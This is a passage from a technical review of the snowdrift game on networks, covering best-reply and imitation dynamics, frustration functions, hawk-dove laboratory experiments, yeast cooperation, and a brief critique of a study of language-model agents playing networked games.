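On the four-neighbour lattice, a checkerboard of cooperators and defectors is an equilibrium at every r, because each player's neighbours all play the opposite strategy. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) notes that best replies produce checkerboard-like patterns on square lattices and honeycomb-like ones on triangular lattices, whereas under imitation cooperators survive in clusters. Half the players in a checkerboard cooperate, which helps explain why the lattice moves the share of cooperators towards one half from both above and below.

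Cooperators survive at every r only when players have just two options. Takesue adds a third, a private solution in which a player gets home by its own means, with between half and all of the effort of clearing the snowdrift. In simulations on the square lattice, players chose best replies with a small chance of error. For r between 0.5 and 0.75, cooperators persisted only if the private solution took more than about seven eighths of the effort of the whole job. For r above 0.75, they appeared only when it took nearly as much effort as the whole job. Otherwise almost everyone chose the private solution.

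By contrast, when players imitate each other in this three-option game, networks widen the range of payoffs at which cooperators survive. In a different game with three strategies, however, *Restoring spatial cooperation with myopic agents in a three-strategy social dilemma* (2023) found that imitation on a lattice harmed cooperation and that best replies undid the harm.

### Best replies on other networks

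In *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) tested the best-reply rule on lattices, random regular graphs, small-world networks and two kinds of scale-free network. With half the players starting as cooperators, they found almost no difference between the networks. The average level of cooperation over all snowdrift games was also the same as in a well-mixed population.

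The equal averages, however, are weak evidence that the network has little effect under this rule. The best-reply rule works the same way for both strategies, and swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns a game with cost ratio r into one with cost ratio 1 − r. So if half the players start as cooperators, the fractions of cooperators at r and 1 − r must add up to 1 on any network, apart from chance. If a network lowers the fraction by 0.1 at r = 0.2, it raises it by 0.1 at r = 0.8, and the two changes cancel in the average. The stronger evidence is that cooperation depended on S and T in nearly the same way on all the networks, with only slight differences in the steps.

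This similarity cannot hold for every network. In a star, where every link runs to the centre, each outer player does best by doing the opposite of the centre. The star therefore has two equilibria at every r between 0 and 1, one in which only the centre cooperates and one in which only the outer players do.

The cost ratio affects only how often each equilibrium occurs. Suppose all players start with a random strategy and then revise one at a time in random order. If the centre starts as a defector, the outer defectors switch to cooperation one by one. The centre switches only if its turn comes while the fraction of cooperators among the outer players is still below 1 − r. In a large star with r below one half, this happens with probability 1 − 2r. A centre that starts as a cooperator never switches. The centre therefore ends up cooperating with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2r)/2, which is 1 −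 r. A similar calculation gives the same answer for r above one half.

When the centre cooperates, almost no other player does. The average fraction of cooperators in a large star is therefore close to r, whereas the replicator prediction is 1 − r. At r = 0.3, the average is about 30 percent instead of 70, and no single run ends near it.

In 2007, the economist Yann Bramoullé analysed games of this kind on arbitrary networks. Cao and Yang (2012), in *A note on anti-coordination and social interactions*, describe his main tool, the frustration function. In the scaled snowdrift game it is

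φ = (1 − r) × (links between two defectors) + r × (links between two cooperators).

When a player with n cooperating neighbours switches from defection to cooperation, φ changes by rn − (1 − r)(k − n), or n − k(1 − r). This is the negative of the player's gain in payoff, so every switch to a better reply lowers φ. Because a network has only finitely many arrangements of strategies, players who revise one at a time must reach an equilibrium on any network.

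The star's two equilibria and the checkerboard all have φ = 0 because no two neighbours play the same strategy. In a triangle, at least two players must play the same strategy, so a network with triangles always has some frustration. Many networks also have equilibria in which φ is above its minimum but no single switch can lower it. For example, on a square lattice that starts with random strategies, checkerboard patches can form that don't line up with each other, and they can stay that way.

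If r is less than one divided by the largest degree, an arrangement is an equilibrium exactly when no two defectors are neighbours and every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. Many arrangements can meet these conditions, with very different numbers of cooperators. Cao and Yang proved Bramoullé's conjecture that finding the least frustrated equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. Players who only follow their own best replies quickly reach an equilibrium, but it may not be the least frustrated one.

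### Memory and learning

In *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2006), players work out after each round which strategy would have earned more against their neighbours, and remember the answers from the last M rounds. Each player then cooperates with a probability equal to the share of those answers that were "cooperate".

On lattices, cooperation again fell in steps at multiples of 1/k. Memory length changed the height of the steps but not their position. With four neighbours and r below one half, a longer memory lowered cooperation. With eight neighbours, the effect varied from step to step. For r between 0.25 and 0.5, cooperation was highest when players remembered five rounds.

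In Wang and colleagues' model, as with best replies without memory, the lattice raises cooperation over only part of the range of r. They report that their curves are symmetric about the point where r and the fraction of cooperators are both one half, so any increase in cooperation at a given r comes with an equal decrease at 1 − r. They nevertheless conclude that the lattice promotes cooperation, because many players still cooperate at high r.

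On Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 4, cooperation peaked at r = 0.49 instead of falling steadily as the cost rose. At r = 0.1, most hubs cooperated and most players with few neighbours defected. At the peak, most hubs defected and players with few neighbours cooperated. Under imitation with accumulated payoffs, the pattern is the reverse of the one at this peak, and cooperation is high because the hubs cooperate.

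The best-reply threshold suggests why cooperation rises as r approaches 0.5 and drops just above it. At both r = 0.1 and r = 0.49, a player with two neighbours cooperates unless both neighbours do. A hub with 50 neighbours defects only if more than 45 of them cooperate at r = 0.1, but 26 are enough at r = 0.49. As r approaches 0.5, hubs therefore defect more readily, and the many players around them respond by cooperating. In a large star, the average fraction of cooperators rises with r for a similar reason. Just above r = 0.5, players with two neighbours cooperate only if neither neighbour does.

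These findings are hard to reconcile with Roca and colleagues' finding that scale-free networks gave practically the same results as lattices. Memory is the obvious difference between the models, but hubs can affect the result under best replies even without memory, as the star network shows. The claim that best replies cancel the effect of the network is therefore better supported for networks where every node has the same number of neighbors than for networks with large hubs.

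Reinforcement learners repeat actions that have worked well for them, so they don't need to know the payoffs of the game, as players who choose best replies do. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, found that such players also form patterns in which neighbours tend to do the opposite of each other. In this respect, learning resembles best replies more than imitation, which makes neighbours tend to act alike. Memory and frustration strongly influenced the patterns.

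### Simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision

When players in the memory model remembered only one round, cooperation swung widely between rounds and never settled. If everyone in an area defects, each player would earn more by cooperating. If they all switch at once, they all have reason to defect in the next round.

Ordinary best replies also cause oscillation if every player revises in every round. Sysi-Aho and colleagues avoided this by having players revise one at a time. Roca and colleagues had each player revise with a probability of only 0.1 or 0.01 per round, and got nearly the same results as with one-at-a-time revision. The oscillation therefore comes from all players revising at once and has little to do with the network.

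Whether players revise simultaneously or one at a time has almost no effect under the replicator rule. Roca and colleagues found that when players copy their best neighbour, timing makes an important difference mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3 (r above about 0.7 in the scaled game). In 1993, Huberman and Glance reported that cooperation on a lattice disappeared when players revised one at a time, and researchers often cite this result as a warning about simultaneous updating. The game they studied belongs to this small region, so the warning does not apply to most snowdrift games.

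Under imitation in proportion to payoff, Tomassini and colleagues found more cooperators when players updated their strategies one at a time than when all updated at once. With one-at-a-time updating, a cooperator is still cooperating after a neighbour copies it, and the two raise each other's payoff before either updates again. When a neighbour copies a defector, both are then defectors and earn less. If everyone updates at once, a cooperator may switch to defection just as its neighbour copies it, so the cooperating pair never forms.

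## Experiments with people, microbes and language models

In simulations, hubs raise cooperation in the snowdrift game when players copy neighbours with higher total payoffs. This mechanism is absent when players instead choose the best reply to their neighbours' strategies. A real network's effect on the balance of cooperators and defectors therefore depends on how its members revise their strategies. No experiment seems to have had people play the snowdrift game on fixed networks that differ in degree heterogeneity, so the effect of hubs on people in this game is unknown. The closest evidence comes from a hawk-dove experiment that in effect compared two small networks, both without hubs.

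### Hawks and doves in one group or two

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2010), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran seven sessions with 12 students and one with 10. Each session had 20 periods of two minutes, and players could switch between hawk and dove at any moment. Two doves earned 9 each, a hawk earned 15 against a dove, a dove earned 3 against a hawk, and two hawks earned nothing. Dividing these payoffs by 9 gives the scaled snowdrift game with r = 2/3, so the replicator equation predicts one third doves.

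In half of the periods, each student played all 11 others at once and received the average payoff. In the other half, the students formed two fixed groups of six, and each played only the six members of the other group. Oprea and colleagues describe this as a comparison of one population with two, but it also compares a complete network with one in which everyone has six neighbours. The second network has no triangles, because members of the same group never play each other.

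| | Everyone plays everyone | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per player | 11 | 6 |
| Doves in the stable state that theory predicts | 33% | 50% |
| Doves after two minutes | 31% | 42% |
| Difference in hawk share between the groups | 23 points | 60 points |
| Total payoff, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

When everyone played everyone, the mix of hawks and doves came close to the replicator prediction within seconds and stayed there. The 23-point difference between the groups is about what chance produces with so few players. When each group played only the other, one group became mostly hawks and the other mostly doves. The share of doves ended about 0.09 above the replicator prediction and was still rising.

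The players' behaviour in the two-group periods looks more like choosing best replies than copying neighbours. If one group consists of doves and the other of hawks, each dove earns 3 and all its neighbours earn 15. Doves that copied their neighbours would become hawks and end the division, but a dove's best reply is to stay a dove, because a hawk among hawks earns nothing. Best replies produce checkerboards on a square lattice for the same reason. The students could not have copied successful members of their own group, because the screen showed only their own results and the averages for the players they faced.

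Students used the strategy with the higher payoff only about 60 percent of the time when everyone played everyone, but the two strategies then earned almost the same. In the two-group periods, where the choice mattered more, they used the better strategy about 80 percent of the time. About half the players spent at least 80 percent of a period on one strategy. The mixture therefore arose partly because some players were habitual hawks and others habitual doves, as in Maynard Smith's interpretation, and not just because everyone switched at random.

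Oprea and colleagues assigned the starting moves at random in every period, but they also found that the group that ended one period with more hawks tended to do so again in the next.

This is the best laboratory evidence that a network can shift the mixture, since the same people played the same game on both networks. But it covers only one cost ratio, r = 2/3. At r = 1/3, the replicator equation predicts 67 percent doves, and a division into one group of hawks and one of doves would lower that share towards 50 percent. A network that raises the share of doves at r = 2/3 may therefore lower it at r = 1/3, a symmetric pattern that best replies also produce in simulations on lattices.

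### What people do without a network

Experiments without a network can help show which update rule people follow. Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, had 96 students in Lausanne play 12 rounds with a fixed, anonymous partner. Half of the pairs played the snowdrift game, and the other half played the prisoner's dilemma. The snowdrift payoffs were 100 times those in the example with b = 3 and c = 2, so r was 0.5.

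Students cooperated in 48 percent of their moves in the snowdrift game, close to the predicted 50 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated in 29 percent, although theory predicts no cooperation in a single round. Cooperation was highest in the first round of both games and then stayed fairly stable.

The close match in the snowdrift game is weaker evidence for the replicator equation than it seems. At a cost ratio of r = 0.5, many other behaviours also produce 50 percent cooperation. Two partners could take turns, one could always do the work for the other, or both could toss a coin. A cost ratio further from one half would distinguish these behaviours from the replicator prediction.

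Kümmerli and colleagues looked for two well-known strategies for repeated games, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. A tit-for-tat player copies its partner's last move. A Pavlov player repeats its own last move if it earned a high payoff and switches otherwise. Neither strategy uses other players' payoffs.

| Last round: own move, partner's move | Tit-for-tat | Pavlov | Best reply to the partner's last move |
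|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the snowdrift game, Kümmerli and colleagues classified 12 of the 48 players as similar to tit-for-tat and 17 as similar to Pavlov. The other 19 fitted neither description and earned less. The classification depends only on the third row of the table, which shows what players did after defecting against a cooperator. Pavlov players and players who choose best replies both defect again in that situation, so some of the 17 may have been choosing best replies. The 12 who resembled tit-for-tat were not choosing best replies, because the best reply in this game is always the opposite of what tit-for-tat does.

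Fixed partners give people a reason to reciprocate. In *Experiments on individual strategy updating in iterated snowdrift game under random rematching*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2018) weakened that reason by changing partners at random. They studied the players' choices with experience-weighted attraction learning, a model in which players come to prefer moves that have earned them more or would have done so. Depending on its parameters, the model can describe players who repeat what has worked, players who choose best replies to what others have done so far, or something in between, but not players who copy high earners.

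*Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk-Dove Game* (Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, 2008) reports a different hawk-dove experiment, which found a large group of self-interested players and little reciprocity. This result fits a best-reply rule better than tit-for-tat. The experiments suggest that people in snowdrift games respond both to their own payoffs and to their opponents' moves, and that the balance between the two varies from person to person. They give little evidence that individuals choose by the replicator rule, even where the replicator equation predicts the overall mix of cooperators and defectors well.

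### Choosing a baseline for experiments

People may not match the replicator prediction even without a network. Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013), in *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, had students play the snowdrift game in groups of five. They mainly studied punishment, but they also ran the game without it at six values of the cost ratio r. As expected, cooperation fell as r rose.

At r = 0.2, the replicator equation predicts 80 percent cooperation, or four cooperators in a group of five, but groups with three were the most common. At r = 0.8, it predicts one cooperator, and groups with one were the most common. About 20 percent of these groups had no cooperators, compared with the 33 percent expected if each student had cooperated independently with a probability of 0.2. Cooperation may therefore have varied less with r than the equation predicts. If so, an experiment on a network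 could find a difference from the equation's prediction that the network did not cause. A control group of similar people in a well-mixed population would be a safer baseline than the equation.

Repeated play makes it harder to design a control group. On a fixed network, players meet the same neighbours in every round and can reward or punish them. Players in a control group that changes partners at random have much less chance to do this. Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, showed that such reciprocity can raise the share of cooperators even in a well-mixed population. They added two types of tit-for-tat player, one that starts by cooperating and one that starts by defecting, to a population of players who always cooperate or always defect.

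A fixed network could raise cooperation in the laboratory through reciprocity alone, even if hubs and clustering had no effect. When the same two players play the scaled game for two or more rounds, a player who always defects earns only 1 + r in total from a tit-for-tat player, who stops cooperating after the first round. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating earn at least 2 each. Against a player who always defects, tit-for-tat earns 1 − r and another defector earns nothing. In a population with only these two strategies, tit-for-tat therefore does better against both and takes over, whatever the value of r.

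### Hubs in the prisoner's dilemma

In a 2012 prisoner's dilemma experiment, 625 people played on a square lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 played on a network with hubs, where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each of 52 rounds, players chose one move for all their neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 35 percent on both networks, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016), which reanalysed the data.

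*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) reviews this experiment and an earlier one with 169 people on an eight-neighbour lattice. Cooperation fell to levels similar to those in control treatments where players got new neighbours every round. The participants did not imitate neighbours who earned more, so the experiments lacked the imitation through which hubs spread cooperation in simulations.

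Many participants were instead "moody conditional cooperators". After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting they responded differently. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) used behaviour from the earlier lattice experiment to model a mixture of these players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The model produced the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

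Although there is evidence against copying, *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) describes players' choices as a mixture of copying the most successful neighbour and choosing at random. In its experiment, groups of 16 students played the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, with four neighbours each. In some groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in others the students moved to random positions after each round. Such random choices would weaken any effect of the network, because they break up groups of cooperators and can turn a cooperating hub into a defector.

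*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* cites many experiments in which fixed networks did not increase cooperation compared with random mixing. As its title indicates, the paper argues that such networks can nevertheless stabilise cooperation.

These results do not show what effect hubs would have in the snowdrift game, because the effect depends on the payoffs as well as the update rule. In the 2012 experiment, a cooperator earned nothing from a defecting neighbour, so cooperating hubs lacked the guaranteed payoff they have in the snowdrift game. With the scaled snowdrift payoffs on the same network, the best-connected cooperators would earn more than every defector with four neighbours if r were below 0.6.

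Players' conditional cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cannot simply carry over to the snowdrift game, because the incentives differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating when one's neighbours cooperate can keep a profitable relationship going. In the snowdrift game, a player gains most in the short run by doing the opposite of its neighbours, and the hawk-dove experiments suggest that many people do so.

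If people in a snowdrift game with hubs do not copy high earners, the large rise in cooperation found in simulations is unlikely to appear. But the network could still change the share of cooperators. In a star where players choose best replies, for example, the average share is close to r instead of 1 − r. Repeating the 2012 experiment with a positive payoff for cooperating with a defector, and with several values of r, would show which of these predictions holds for people.

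### Yeast

A microbe inherits its strategy from its parent cell rather than choosing it, and strains that grow faster become more common. Models in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs therefore suit microbes better than they suit people.

Assaf and Mobilia cite a 2009 yeast study by Gore and colleagues as experimental support for the snowdrift game. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into sugars that yeast can use. Most of these sugars drift away to other cells, but the producers keep a small share. When producers are rare, this share lets them grow faster than cells that do not make the enzyme. When producers are common, the other cells get plenty of sugar without the burden of making the enzyme, so they grow faster. The producers (cooperators) and the other cells (defectors) therefore coexist, as the replicator equation predicts for the snowdrift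 game.

This coexistence in a well-mixed liquid culture confirms the baseline but does not measure how a network would shift the balance. Growing the same strains on a surface would keep offspring near their parents, much as on a lattice. Simulations under the replicator rule suggest that cooperators would then be less common than in liquid if making the enzyme slows their growth a lot, and more common if it slows their growth very little. The comparison would be imperfect because sugar spreads gradually over a surface instead of reaching a fixed set of neighbours.

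Growing yeast on a surface would not create hubs, but an experimenter could create them by growing yeast in separate containers and moving cells between them, with a few containers exchanging cells with many others. Each node would then be a whole population with its own mix of cooperators and defectors, so results for networks of individual players would not apply directly.

### Language-model agents

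In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) placed 50 agents on networks with an average of about four neighbours and had them play for 20 rounds. All the agents ran on the same small language model, and each had a prompt describing one of 16 personality types. The main game was a prisoner's dilemma, but Qiu also ran a snowdrift game with payoffs for which the replicator equation predicts one third cooperation. The reported cooperation rate was 0.57 on a network of equal degrees, 0.48 and 0.44 on small-world networks with little and much rewiring, and 0.50 on a scale-free network. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rate counts the links on which both agents cooperate. If it does so here too, the reported payoffs imply that agents cooperated in about 75 percent of their moves on the equal-degree network and in just under 70 percent on the scale-free one. Both figures are far above the prediction, and the prompts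 are a more likely cause than the network, because pairs of agents without prompts cooperated in only 7 percent of their moves in the prisoner's dilemma. The differences between networks are also hard to interpret with so few agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the random seed moved the rate on the equal-degree network between 0.48 and 0.65, a wider range than the gap between any two networks in the snowdrift game. The equal-degree network had the lowest measured clustering of the four, 0.09 compared with 0.26 on the scale-free network, which contradicts Qiu's suggestion that high clustering helped cooperation there. The agents chose a separate move for each neighbour and did not copy high earners, so the results do not test how hubs affect cooperation under imitation.
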